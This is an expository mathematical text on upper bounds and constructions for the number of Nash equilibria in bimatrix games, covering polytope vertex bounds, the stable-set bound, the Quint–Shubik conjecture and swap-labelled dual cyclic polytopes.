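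The numbers hᵢ do not depend on the height function. Every k-dimensional face has one highest vertex, and k of the edges arriving there span the face. Conversely, any k edges that arrive at a vertex of a simple polytope span a face whose highest vertex is that one. The number of k-dimensional faces is therefore the sum of hᵢ·C(i, k) over all i. These equations determine every hᵢ from the numbers of faces. Negating the height function turns a vertex with i arriving edges into one with m − i, so hᵢ = hₘ₋ᵢ.

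Next, consider the facets as polytopes of their own. A vertex v lies on m facets, and each of them contains all the edges at v except one. If i edges arrive at v, then i of these facets omit an arriving edge and m − i omit a departing one. Write hᵢ(F) for the count within a facet F. Adding over all facets gives

Σ hᵢ(F) = (i + 1)hᵢ₊₁ + (m − i)hᵢ.

No hᵢ(F) is larger than hᵢ, because we can choose a height function that puts the vertices of F below all the others, and then every edge arriving at a vertex of F lies in F. With at most m + n facets, the sum on the left is at most (m + n)hᵢ, so

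hᵢ₊₁ ≤ hᵢ·(n + i)/(i + 1).

Since h₀ = 1, this gives hᵢ ≤ C(n+i−1, i). The two formulas follow from this bound for the first half of the sequence and the symmetry for the second half.

| game | largest possible h₀, h₁, …, hₘ | largest number of vertices of P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 8 |
| 4 × 4 | 1, 4, 10, 4, 1 | 20 |
| 4 × 5 | 1, 5, 15, 5, 1 | 27 |
| 5 × 5 | 1, 5, 15, 15, 5, 1 | 42 |
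| 6 × 6 | 1, 6, 21, 56, 21, 6, 1 | 112 |

In a 4 × 5 game, Q can have 30 vertices, so P gives the better bound. In general, the polytope of the player with fewer strategies gives the tighter one, so a nondegenerate game with m ≤ n has at most g(m, n) − 1 Nash equilibria. This bound goes back to Keiding's *On the Maximal Number of Nash Equilibria in an nxn Bimatrix Game* (1997).

For square games with n = 2ℓ, the formula simplifies to (4/3)·C(3ℓ, ℓ). Increasing ℓ by one adds two strategies per player and multiplies the bound by a factor that approaches 27/4, or 6.75, from below. Each additional strategy per player therefore multiplies the bound by about √6.75, or 2.6. This is the 2.6ⁿ growth rate that made vertex enumeration faster than support enumeration.

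A simple polytope with m + n facets reaches g(m, n) vertices exactly when it is *dual-neighborly*, which means that any ⌊m/2⌋ of its facets have a point in common. In four or five dimensions, any two facets must meet.

### Faces that lose a vertex

The vertex bound uses only the number of vertices, but the shape of a polytope can also prevent some of its vertices from having partners, whatever the labels are. The parity theorem gives a small improvement because it shows that the number of completely labelled pairs is even. If the polytope with fewer vertices has an odd number of them, at least one therefore has no partner. For 4 × 5 games this reduces the bound from 26 Nash equilibria to 25.

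Triangular faces reduce it further. In a simple polytope, c vertices that are all neighbours of one another are the corners of a face that is a simplex, such as a triangle (c = 3) or a tetrahedron (c = 4). At most two of these vertices can belong to equilibria. The proof needs only labels:

1. The simplex has dimension c − 1, so it lies on m − c + 1 facets of P, and all its vertices have the labels of these facets.
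2. As a polytope of its own, the simplex has c facets. Each of them comes from one further facet of P, so the vertices of the simplex have at most (m − c + 1) + c = m + 1 different labels between them.
3. A partner of any of these vertices must have the other n − 1 labels. In a nondegenerate game, the points of Q with n − 1 given labels form at most a single edge, which has only two ends.

Both triangles of the prism in the running game are examples of this. The corners of the triangle with label 5 are a, b and the vertex for pure row 2. Their labels are all among 1, 3, 4 and 5, so their partners must have label 2. The edge of the pentagon with label 2 ends at c and d, which are the partners of a and b, so the vertex for pure row 2 has no partner. Similarly, the triangle with label 2 contains the origin and pure row 1, which have partners, and pure row 3, which has none. Since the triangles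 are disjoint and each has a vertex without a partner, P has at most 6 − 2 = 4 equilibrium vertices, and the running game has four.

If P has V vertices, including disjoint groups of c₁, c₂, … vertices in which every two are joined by an edge of P, then the game has at most V − (c₁ − 2) − (c₂ − 2) − … completely labelled pairs.

Every two-dimensional face with an odd number of sides, such as a triangle, has at least one vertex that is not an equilibrium vertex. Neighbouring equilibrium vertices have opposite indices, so if every vertex belonged to an equilibrium, their indices would alternate in sign around the polygon, which is impossible with an odd number of vertices. The pentagon Q of the running game must therefore have an unmatched vertex, and it is the one for pure column 5.

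The odd-polygon bound implies that a simplex has at most two equilibrium vertices. Any three corners of a simplex form a triangle, and by the odd-polygon bound, at least one corner of a triangle is not an equilibrium vertex.

### The stable-set bound

The alternating-sign argument also applies to the whole polytope. A *stable set* is a set of vertices no two of which are neighbours. Half of the completely labelled pairs have index +1 and half −1. No two equilibrium vertices with the same index are neighbours, so the equilibrium vertices of P split into two disjoint stable sets of equal size. If s is the largest size for which P has two such sets, the game has at most 2s completely labelled pairs. This is the *stable-set bound* of Ickstadt and colleagues.

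In the prism, a stable set has at most one vertex from each triangle, so s is at most 2 and the bound is 4. The running game attains this bound. The origin and b form the stable set for index −1, and pure row 1 and a form the stable set for index +1.

The stable-set bound is never weaker than the bounds for single faces, and it is sometimes stronger than the simplex bound. A pentagonal prism has ten vertices and no triangles, so the simplex bound excludes nothing. But a stable set has at most two vertices in each pentagon, so the stable-set bound is 8, the most that two stable sets can contain. In the n-dimensional cube, the vertices with an even number of ones and those with an odd number form two stable sets of 2ⁿ⁻¹ vertices each, so the stable-set bound excludes nothing. No smaller bound is possible there, because every vertex is an equilibrium vertex in the coordination game.

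A computer can find s by solving an integer linear program. Each vertex i has two variables, pᵢ and qᵢ, which are 1 if the vertex belongs to the first or the second set, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the sum of all the variables under the conditions

pᵢ + pⱼ ≤ 1 and qᵢ + qⱼ ≤ 1 for every edge ij,

pᵢ + qᵢ ≤ 1 for every vertex i, and Σpᵢ = Σqᵢ.

Finding large stable sets is hard in general graphs, but the polytopes for small games have only a few dozen vertices. The calculation uses neither the payoffs nor the labels, so one run covers all games with a polytope of the given shape.

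### Games with two or three rows

If the row player has two strategies, P is a polygon with at most n + 2 vertices, so a 2 × n game has at most n + 1 Nash equilibria. When n is odd, n + 1 is even, and parity reduces the maximum to n. Both values are attained, and the following 2 × 4 game illustrates the even case.

| | column 3 | column 4 | column 5 | column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 6 |
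| row 2 | 1, 6 | 0, 5 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

As the probability of row 1 rises from 0 to 1, the column player's best response changes from column 3 to 4 to 5 to 6, with ties at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The row player prefers row 2 against columns 3 and 5, and row 1 against columns 4 and 6. Each tie therefore gives a mixed equilibrium, in which the column player uses the two tied columns with probability 1/2 each. The pure equilibria (row 2, column 3) and (row 1, column 6) bring the total to five. All six vertices of the hexagon P have partners. Without column 6, P is a pentagon and column 5 is the best response to row 1. The row player would then deviate to row 2, so only three equilibria remain.

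With three rows, P is a three-dimensional polytope with at most n + 3 facets. By Euler's formula, vertices − edges + facets = 2. In a simple polytope of this dimension, each vertex has three edges and each edge has two ends, so there are 3/2 as many edges as vertices. With n + 3 facets, P therefore has 2n + 2 vertices, and the game has at most 2n + 1 Nash equilibria. Quint and Shubik (1994) had already derived this bound in *On the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game*.

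The bound can be attained only if every vertex of P has a partner, which requires every facet to have an even number of sides. This is possible for n = 3, where P can be a cube, and *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* contains games that attain the bound for every n ≥ 5. The bound cannot be attained for n = 4. P would have ten vertices and fifteen edges, and since each edge belongs to two facets, its seven facets would have thirty sides in total. Seven even numbers of at least 4 add up to 30 only if six of them are 4 and one is 6, and no polytope has those facets.

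No polytope has six quadrilaterals and one hexagon as its facets. The hexagon would border all six quadrilaterals. Each quadrilateral would share one side with the hexagon and two with neighbouring quadrilaterals, and the six remaining sides would form a ring around an eighth facet, as in a hexagonal prism. So at least one vertex of P has no partner, and by parity at least two have none. A 3 × 4 game therefore has at most eight completely labelled pairs and seven Nash equilibria. The 3 × 3 coordination game with a strictly dominated column added has seven equilibria, so the maximum is the same as for 3 × 3 games.

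### The Quint–Shubik conjecture

Quint and Shubik proved in 1994 that every odd number from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1 is the number of equilibria of some n × n game. They conjectured that 2ⁿ − 1, the number in the coordination game, is the maximum. In *A Theorem on the Number of Nash Equilibria in a Bimatrix Game* (1997), they stated the conjecture for nondegenerate games.

There are also 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of rows, so the conjecture would follow if no two equilibria had the same support for the row player. In general, two equilibria can combine the same rows with different columns, but this cannot happen in a nondegenerate game where both players always get the same payoff, so that B = A. Let (x, y) and (x̂, ŷ) be equilibria with payoffs u and û in which the row player uses the same rows. Every row in the support of x̂ is a best response to y, so x̂ᵀAy = u. The column player has the same payoffs and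 cannot get more than û against x̂, so u ≤ û. Exchanging the two equilibria gives û ≤ u. Hence u = û, so y is a best response to x̂ and (x̂, y) is an equilibrium. In a nondegenerate game each equilibrium strategy has only one partner, so x̂ = x, and then ŷ = y.

Quint and Shubik proved this case in 2002, as von Stengel notes in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012). He adds that a symmetric n × n game has at most 2ⁿ − 1 symmetric equilibria, because each has a single support that determines it. A symmetric game can have more equilibria in total, since the players may use different strategies.

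For general games with n ≤ 3, the conjecture follows from the vertex bounds, which are 3 for 2 × 2 games and 7 for 3 × 3 games. For n = 4, the vertex bound of 19 is larger than the conjectured 15. Keiding proved the conjecture for this case using Grünbaum and Sreedharan's 1967 list of the 37 *combinatorial types* of simple four-dimensional polytopes with eight facets. Two polytopes have the same combinatorial type if their vertices lie on their facets in the same pattern. Keiding found enough disjoint triangles in these polytopes to rule out more than 16 equilibrium vertices.

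One of the types with 20 vertices is the dual cyclic polytope. With its facets numbered from 1 to 8 in their natural order, facets 2 and 4 meet in a triangle, as do facets 4 and 6, 6 and 8, and 8 and 2. The vertices of the first triangle lie on the facets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. Adding 2, 4 or 6 to these numbers, and continuing with 1 after 8, gives the other triangles. No two of the four triangles share a vertex, so at least four vertices have no partner, and at most 16 remain.

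McLennan and Park (1997), in *Generic 4x4 Two Person Games Have At Most 15 Nash Equilibria*, proved the same result without enumerating polytopes, using lemmas about which equilibria can occur together. The stable-set bound gives a third proof. This bound is 16 for three of the 37 types and at most 14 for the others. The three types are the four-dimensional cube, the dual cyclic polytope and one other dual-neighborly polytope, and all three occur in games with 15 Nash equilibria. In these games, P and Q have the same type.

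The conjecture fails for n ≥ 6. Von Stengel's *New maximal numbers of equilibria in bimatrix games* (1999) refuted it with a 6 × 6 game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63. Only n = 5 remained open, with a conjectured maximum of 31 and a vertex bound of 41, until Ickstadt and colleagues proved the conjecture for that case in 2025.

### The proof for 5 × 5 games

The number of completely labelled pairs is even, so the proof only needs to exclude games with 34 or more such pairs. It treats dual-neighborly polytopes, which have 42 vertices, separately from the others.

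Firsching classified the simple dual-neighborly five-dimensional polytopes with ten facets in 2017 and found 159,375 types. Ickstadt and colleagues calculated the largest stable set of each. None of these sets has more than 16 vertices, so a game in which P or Q is dual-neighborly has at most 32 completely labelled pairs. Von Stengel and Vissarion Fisikopoulos had obtained the same result in 2015, using disjoint simplices and a list of 159,750 combinatorial objects that includes all these polytopes. The two calculations used different lists and different bounds, which makes an error in this part of the proof unlikely. The 2015 attempt did not succeed for polytopes that are not dual-neighborly.

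If neither P nor Q is dual-neighborly, the cases cannot be checked directly, because nobody has a list of all simple five-dimensional polytopes with ten facets. But P and Q each have at most 40 vertices, and each has two facets that do not meet. Let P₁ and P₂ be two such facets of P, with labels 1 and 2. Each is a four-dimensional polytope with at most eight facets, because it can meet only the eight facets of P other than P₁ and P₂. Each is therefore on the list of 37 types or has fewer than eight facets.

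The stable-set bound also holds for a single facet F of P. This requires a proof because the equilibria on F might have had unequal numbers of each index. If the label of F is a row, the row player does not use that row anywhere on F. Deleting the row gives a smaller game in which F is the row player's polytope and all the equilibria on F are still equilibria, so the bound applies to F. If the label is a column, one can first transform the polytopes so that an equilibrium on F becomes the artificial equilibrium. The label of F is then a row of the new game, so the first case applies.

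Let P₁ and P₂ be the facets of P with labels 1 and 2, and define Q₁ and Q₂ similarly for Q. Label 1 occurs exactly once in every completely labelled pair, so either the vertex of P lies on P₁ or the vertex of Q lies on Q₁, but not both. The number of pairs is therefore the number of equilibrium vertices on P₁ plus the number on Q₁. Computer calculations with the 1,142 types of simple four-dimensional polytopes with nine facets show that Q₁ has at most 20 equilibrium vertices. A game with 34 completely labelled pairs thus needs at least 14 on P₁ and, by the same argument with label 2, at least 14 on P₂.

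Such a game can also leave at most six of the 40 vertices of P unmatched. As P₁ and P₂ are disjoint, one of them has at most three unmatched vertices. Of all the types with a stable-set bound of at least 14, only two can have so few:

- The four-dimensional cube has 16 vertices, and all of them can be equilibrium vertices.
- The *semi-cube* has 17 vertices and three disjoint triangles, so at most 14 of its vertices can be equilibrium vertices.

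The same reasoning applies to Q.

Suppose first that P₁ is a semi-cube. Then Q₁ has exactly 20 equilibrium vertices. According to the calculations, only 39 of the 1,142 types allow this, and none has a three-dimensional cube as a facet. A facet of Q that was a four-dimensional cube would meet Q₁ in a three-dimensional cube, so Q has no such facet. The two disjoint facets of Q must therefore both be semi-cubes, since any other combination would leave at least seven vertices unmatched. Exchanging the roles of P and Q shows that P₂ is a semi-cube too, so Q₂ also has 20 equilibrium vertices.

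Each facet of the 39 types has at least five unmatched vertices. Q has two such facets, and each of its other eight has at least three, so the counts over all facets sum to at least 2·5 + 8·3 = 34. Each vertex lies on five facets and is counted five times, so the number of unmatched vertices is at least 34/5, and therefore at least seven. This leaves at most 33 of Q's 40 vertices with partners, and since the number with partners is even, it is at most 32.

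In the remaining case, P₁ is a four-dimensional cube and Q also has a facet of this type. If P₁ had fewer than 16 equilibrium vertices, Q₁ would need at least 19 and would again have to be one of the 39 types. This is impossible because Q₁ would then have a three-dimensional cube as a facet. So all 16 vertices of P₁ have partners. Since P₁ and P₂ do not meet, none of these vertices has label 2, and all the partners lie on Q₂. Opposite facets of the cube P₁ have different labels, and from each such pair of labels, a partner has the one its vertex lacks. The 16 partners therefore also form a cube. Each vertex of this cube already has four neighbours, the most a vertex of the simple polytope Q₂ can have, so Q₂ has no other vertices. Counting by label 2 instead of label 1, the game has 16 completely labelled pairs on Q₂ and at most 16 on P₂, for a total of at most 32.

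A 5 × 5 game therefore has at most 31 Nash equilibria. The proof assumes that the published lists of polytopes are complete. It also relies on computer calculations, whose data Ickstadt and colleagues have made public.

### 4 × 5 games

*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* uses the same lists for 4 × 5 games, where the vertex bound is 26. P has four dimensions and Q has five, and both have at most nine facets. The stable-set bound is at most 20 for each of the 1,142 types of P with nine facets and each of the 322 types of Q. By parity, a game with more than 18 completely labelled pairs has at least 20, so both of its polytopes must have a bound of exactly 20. This leaves the same 39 types for P and 68 for Q.

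The stable-set bound considers each polytope separately, so it cannot show whether the labels of P and Q are compatible. Checking this required a search that fixed the labels on the nine facets of P and tried all 9! = 362,880 ways to put the same labels on the facets of Q. Across all 39 × 68 = 2,652 pairs of types, this gives about 962 million cases, and none has more than 18 completely labelled pairs. Since a pair of dual cyclic polytopes has 18, the maximum for 4 × 5 games is 17 Nash equilibria, only two more than for 4 × 4 games.

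Here the stable-set bound is not sharp, since it allows 20 equilibrium vertices in each polytope. For 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 games it gives the exact maximum, though the polytopes that are not dual-neighborly need some additional work.

A search of this kind is not feasible for much larger games, because the number of labellings grows factorially with the number of facets. In a 6 × 6 game each polytope can have twelve facets, so every pair of types would have 12!, or about 479 million, labellings. The number of types also grows quickly, from three dual-neighborly types in four dimensions with eight facets to 159,375 in five dimensions with ten facets. The maximum for 6 × 6 games is still unknown.

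| game | vertices of P, at most | vertex bound on Nash equilibria | true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × n, n even | n + 2 | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| 2 × n, n odd | n + 2 | n + 1 | n |
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 × n, n ≥ 5 | 2n + 2 | 2n + 1 | 2n + 1 |
| 4 × 4 | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 4 × 5 | 27 | 26 | 17 |
| 5 × 5 | 42 | 41 | 31 |
| 6 × 6 | 112 | 111 | unknown, at least 75 |

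## Constructing games with many equilibria

The upper bounds are derived from the shapes of P and Q. To find out how close a game can come to these bounds, we can choose two polytopes with many vertices and then derive the payoffs from them.

### From polytopes to payoffs

Take a simple polytope of dimension m and a simple polytope of dimension n, each with m + n facets, and number the facets of each from 1 to m + n. If some pair of vertices (p, q) is completely labelled, then each label occurs exactly once in the pair, and we can renumber the labels so that p has 1 to m and q has m + 1 to m + n.

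We use the slacks of the m facets that meet at p as new coordinates x₁, …, xₘ, as we did when we moved an equilibrium to the origin. The other n inequalities hold strictly at the origin, so their right-hand sides are positive, and we can scale each inequality to make its right-hand side 1. The coefficients of each scaled inequality form a column of B. Doing the same at q gives the rows of A.

The game (A, B) has the two given polytopes as P and Q. Its Nash equilibria are the completely labelled pairs other than (p, q), which becomes the artificial equilibrium. Vujić (2022), in *Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions of finite games*, credits this converse to von Stengel. A polytope with fewer than m + n facets also works, because a missing label can belong to an inequality that never binds, which adds a strictly dominated strategy.

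To build a game with many equilibria, we therefore need two polytopes with many vertices and a labelling of their facets that gives as many vertices as possible a partner in the other polytope.

The simplest construction adds one strategy for each player to an existing game whose equilibrium payoffs are positive. Both players get 1 if they both choose their new strategies, and 0 if only one of them does. P and Q become prisms over the old P and Q, each with a new coordinate between 0 and 1. Each completely labelled pair of the old game gives two pairs of the new one, with both new coordinates equal to 0 or both equal to 1. Repeating this step from a 1 × 1 game produces the coordination game, which has 2ⁿ pairs. To get more pairs, we have to start from other polytopes.

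### Unit vector games

In a unit vector game, each column of A has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while B is arbitrary. Let f(j) be the row in which column j has its 1, which is the row player's only best response to column j. In the polytope Q, the entries yⱼ of the columns with f(j) = i add up to at most 1 for each row i. We can leave Q out if we label the payoff inequality of column j in P with f(j) instead of the column's number. The facets of P then have only the labels 1 to m, and several facets can share a label.

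Savani and von Stengel show that the Nash equilibria of the game correspond to the nonzero vertices of P that have all m labels.

- Let (x, y) be a completely labelled pair in P × Q and let i be a row. If xᵢ = 0, then x has label i. If xᵢ > 0, row i is a best response, so (Ay)ᵢ = 1 and the column player uses some column j with f(j) = i. This column is a best response to x, so its inequality binds and x has label i.
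- Let x be a vertex with all m labels. For each row i with xᵢ > 0, the label i must come from a binding column j with f(j) = i. Set yⱼ = 1 for one such column per row and all other entries of y to 0. Every row in the support of x is then a best response, and so is every column that the column player uses.

The proof also shows that in any equilibrium of a nondegenerate unit vector game, the column player mixes evenly over some number k of columns, and the row player's payoff is 1/k.

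For example, let A be the 3 × 3 identity matrix and let B have the rows (0, 2, 4), (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0). At x = (1/3, 2/3, 0), columns 4 and 5 both give the column player 2, and column 6 gives 4/3. The new labels of columns 4 and 5 are 1 and 2, and row 3 is unplayed, so x has all three labels. The game's only equilibrium consists of x and the column strategy that plays columns 4 and 5 with probability 1/2 each.

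Every bimatrix game can be turned into a unit vector game. The equilibria of (A, B) are the symmetric equilibria of the larger game from the linear complementarity problem, whose payoff matrix C combines A and Bᵀ. In the unit vector game where the row player's matrix is the identity and the column player's is Cᵀ, the row player's equilibrium strategies are exactly the strategies of those symmetric equilibria. McLennan and Tourky introduced games of this kind in 2010 as *imitation games*. The running game becomes a 5 × 5 imitation game with three equilibria.

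### Three rows and three colours

For a 3 × n game, P is three-dimensional and has at most 2n + 2 vertices. In a unit vector game, all of them are equilibrium vertices if the three facets at every vertex have the labels 1, 2 and 3. If we treat the labels as colours, the task is to colour the facets so that neighbouring facets differ.

All vertices can have partners only if every facet has an even number of sides, as the odd-polygon bound showed. This condition is also sufficient. To prove this, we give the three facets at one vertex different colours and then move along the edges. Each edge lies on two facets that already have colours, so the third facet at its far end must take the remaining colour. Going around a facet with an even number of sides brings back the colours we started with. Any closed route on the surface can be built from trips around single facets, so the colours never conflict.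 This result is related to the four-colour theorem for maps but is easier to prove.

*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* gives suitable polytopes for n = 3 and for every n ≥ 5. If n is odd, a prism over a polygon with n + 1 sides has n + 3 facets, all with an even number of sides. If n is even and at least 6, the paper starts with a prism over a polygon with n − 2 sides and cuts off one corner with three new facets. The new facets are quadrilaterals, two of the old quadrilaterals become hexagons, and the top gains two vertices. Both constructions yield games with 2n + 1 Nash equilibria, the maximum.

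For n = 6, the prism is a cube, and the cut gives the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

| | column 4 | column 5 | column 6 | column 7 | column 8 | column 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 | 0, 4 |
| row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 2 |

Columns 4 to 6 give the three sides of the cube that do not contain the origin, and columns 7 to 9 give the three cuts. The cuts remove one vertex of the cube and add seven, so P has 14 vertices. All of them have the labels 1, 2 and 3, which gives 13 Nash equilibria. Permuting the three rows, together with the matching columns, doesn't change the game, so the equilibria fall into five kinds.

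| row player's strategy | columns in the column player's even mixture | equilibria of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 4, 5 | 3 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 4, 5, 9 | 3 |
| (5/16, 5/16, 3/8) | 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

The row player uses all three rows in seven of these equilibria, each time against a different set of columns.

### Dual cyclic polytopes

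With four or more rows, the Upper Bound Theorem allows many more vertices than a prism has, and the dual cyclic polytopes attain the bound. A *cyclic polytope* is the smallest convex body that contains N given points on the *moment curve*, the set of points (t, t², …, tᵐ) for real t. If the origin lies inside the cyclic polytope, its dual has a facet given by c·z ≤ 1 for each vertex c of the cyclic polytope, and a vertex for each of its facets.

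A facet of the cyclic polytope lies in a hyperplane that passes through m of the points and has all the others on one side. A hyperplane meets the moment curve at the zeros of a polynomial in t of degree at most m, so they meet at most m times. The curve therefore meets the hyperplane only at the m chosen points, and it crosses to the other side at each of them. The remaining points are all on the same side exactly when an even number of chosen points lies between any two of them.

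If the N facets of the dual cyclic polytope are numbered in the order of the points on the curve, each vertex can be described by a string of N bits, with a 1 for every facet that contains it. The vertices are exactly the strings with m ones in which every run of ones between two zeros has even length. This is the *Gale evenness* condition, named after David Gale. For m = 4 and N = 8, the string 01101100 is a vertex, but 01010011 is not, because it has a single 1 between two zeros. For m = 2, the two ones must be adjacent or at opposite ends of the string, so the vertices are those of an ordinary polygon.

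If m = 2ℓ, a string of length N = m + n can consist of ℓ blocks 11 and n zeros, which gives C(n+ℓ, ℓ) strings. It can also have a 1 at each end, with ℓ − 1 blocks 11 and n zeros between them, which gives C(n+ℓ−1, ℓ−1) more. The total is the bound g(m, n) of the Upper Bound Theorem. When m is even, moving the last bit of a string to the front gives another valid string, so the facets are in effect arranged in a circle.

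### The swap labelling

Let P and Q both be the dual cyclic polytope of dimension 4 with eight facets. The facets of P, in their natural order, have labels 1 to 8, and those of Q have labels 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7. This *swap labelling* exchanges 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on.

To find the partner of a vertex of P, we first flip every bit in its string, which gives the labels the vertex lacks. We then exchange the two bits in each of the four pairs of positions to translate labels into facets of Q. Together, these steps swap 11 and 00 and leave 01 and 10 unchanged. The vertex has a partner if the new string also satisfies the Gale evenness condition.

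The table covers all 20 vertices of P, and its strings are written with a space after every second bit. If the two strings in a row are valid and different, they are each other's partners, so the row accounts for two vertices of P.

| vertex of P | after exchanging 11 and 00 | vertices of P with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 11 11 00 00 | 00 00 11 11 | 2 |
| 11 01 10 00 | 00 01 10 11 | 2 |
| 11 00 11 00 | 00 11 00 11 | 2 |
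| 11 00 01 10 | 00 11 01 10 | 2 |
| 11 00 00 11 | 00 11 11 00 | 2 |
| 01 10 11 00 | 01 10 00 11 | 2 |
| 01 10 01 10 | 01 10 01 10 | 1 |
| 10 11 00 01 | 10 00 11 01 | 2 |
| 10 01 10 01 | 10 01 10 01 | 1 |
| 01 11 10 00 | 01 00 10 11 | 0 |
| 00 01 11 10 | 11 01 00 10 | 0 |
| 10 00 01 11 | 10 11 01 00 | 0 |
| 11 10 00 01 | 00 10 11 01 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the vertex of P has labels 1, 2, 4 and 5. The string 00 01 10 11 stands for the facets of Q in positions 4, 5, 7 and 8, which have labels 3, 6, 8 and 7.

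The first seven rows contain the 13 strings made up of the blocks 11, 00 and 0110. The next two rows contain the three strings that begin with 10, end with 01 and have these blocks in between. This gives 13 + 3 = 16 completely labelled pairs. Taking any one of them as the artificial equilibrium gives a 4 × 4 game with 15 Nash equilibria. Each of the four vertices without a partner lies on four consecutive facets, starting with an even-numbered one and counting 1 as the successor of 8.

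If P and Q had identical labels, only 12 pairs would match.

### The general formula and the 6 × 6 game

The same pattern works for every game with an even number of rows m = 2ℓ and an even number of columns n = 2k. Let σ(ℓ, k) be the number of strings that consist of blocks 11, 00 and 0110 and have 2ℓ ones and 2k zeros. A string with i blocks 0110 has ℓ − i blocks 11 and k − i blocks 00, so

σ(ℓ, k) = Σ (ℓ + k − i)! / (i! (ℓ − i)! (k − i)!),

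where i runs from 0 to the smaller of ℓ and k. The swap labelling gives σ(ℓ, k) + σ(ℓ−1, k−1) completely labelled pairs. If m or n is odd, a similar construction applies. In a 4 × 5 game, label 9 stays in place, and the construction gives 13 + 5 = 18 pairs, the maximum for that size.

For 6 × 6 games, the formula gives 63 + 13 = 76 pairs and therefore 75 Nash equilibria. Von Stengel used a game with this many equilibria to refute the Quint–Shubik conjecture in 1999. For odd n, the best known construction adds one strategy per player to the game with n − 1 strategies each, which doubles the number of pairs.

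| n × n game | Quint–Shubik conjecture, 2ⁿ − 1 | Nash equilibria constructed | vertex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 5 × 5 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| 6 × 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 7 × 7 | 127 | 151 | 239 |
| 8 × 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 |
| 10 × 10 | 1,023 | 2,003 | 4,003 |
| 12 × 12 | 4,095 | 10,671 | 24,751 |

For large even n, Vujić gives the number of equilibria in the constructed games as about 0.95 · 2.414ⁿ/√n and the vertex bound as about 0.92 · 2.598ⁿ/√n. The base 2.414 is 1 + √2, so adding two strategies per player multiplies the number of equilibria by a factor that approaches (1 + √2)², or about 5.83. The corresponding factor for the bound approaches 6.75.

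Von Stengel (1997), in *New lower bounds for the number of equilibria in bimatrix games*, had already given explicit payoffs for the 6 × 6 game, which Vujić reprints. If we exchange the column player's first two strategies with the last two, the game becomes symmetric, so one matrix is enough to describe it. The row player's payoffs are:

| | col. 7 | col. 8 | col. 9 | col. 10 | col. 11 | col. 12 |
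|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 1776 | −8976 | 19976 | −20526 | 9504 | −660 |
| row 2 | −8514 | 52764 | −130944 | 168124 | −111771 | 31680 |
| row 3 | 29216 | −178761 | 451176 | −586476 | 397584 | −113850 |
| row 4 | 14124 | −84436 | 208626 | −263076 | 171204 | −45936 |
| row 5 | 72336 | −461736 | 1227336 | −1718376 | 1303104 | −453420 |
| row 6 | 48081 | −300036 | 774576 | −1039236 | 737154 | −227040 |

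The column player's matrix is the transpose of this one. In one equilibrium, each player uses their third and fourth strategies with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 and gets 6,468. Switching to one of the other four strategies would give 2,618, −2,772, −35,112 or −2,772. Vujić examined all 923 pairs of supports of equal size by computer, and 75 of them give equilibria. A symmetric 6 × 6 game has at most 63 symmetric equilibria, so in at least 12 of the 75 the players use different mixed strategies.

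### How good the swap labelling is

In *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel prove that no other labelling of dual cyclic polytopes gives more equilibria in 4 × n and 6 × n games with n even.

For four rows, P has (n² + 5n + 4)/2 vertices, and under the swap labelling n²/2 + 2n of them have partners. The other n/2 + 2 vertices lie on four consecutive facets, the first of them even-numbered, as in the 4 × 4 game. Each is a corner of a triangle whose other two corners have partners. As in the proof for 4 × 4 games, these triangles are disjoint and each must contain a vertex without a partner, so n/2 + 2 is the smallest possible number of such vertices.

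The proof for six rows also uses tetrahedra, each of which loses at least two vertices. For n = 6, six disjoint tetrahedra lose 12 vertices and 24 further triangles lose 24. This leaves 112 − 36 = 76, which the swap labelling attains. Vujić reached the same figure for 6 × 6 games in 2022. A 6 × 6 game with more than 75 equilibria would therefore need a different shape for both P and Q.

If the number of rows is fixed and n grows, almost every vertex of P has a partner. The 1s in a vertex's string form about m/2 blocks 11 among many zeros, so the blocks are usually far apart. An isolated block that starts at an odd position is one of the allowed blocks 11, and one that starts at an even position is part of an allowed block 0110. A vertex typically has no partner only if two blocks touch and the combined block starts at an even position. For even m and n, the fraction of vertices without a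 partner is about C(m/2, 2)/n, and it is of order 1/n in the other cases too. For example, the construction gives a 4 × 100 game with 5,200 completely labelled pairs, while P has 5,252 vertices. Since the vertex bound holds for all games, no construction can improve on this one by more than a fraction of order 1/n.

Identical labels on P and Q match far fewer pairs, 2·C(m/2 + n/2, m/2). For large n, this is about half of the vertices when m = 4 and a quarter when m = 6. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* puts these shares at a quarter and an eighth, but its count omits the strings that begin and end with an odd number of zeros. The paper's own figure of 12 pairs for the 4 × 4 game includes them.

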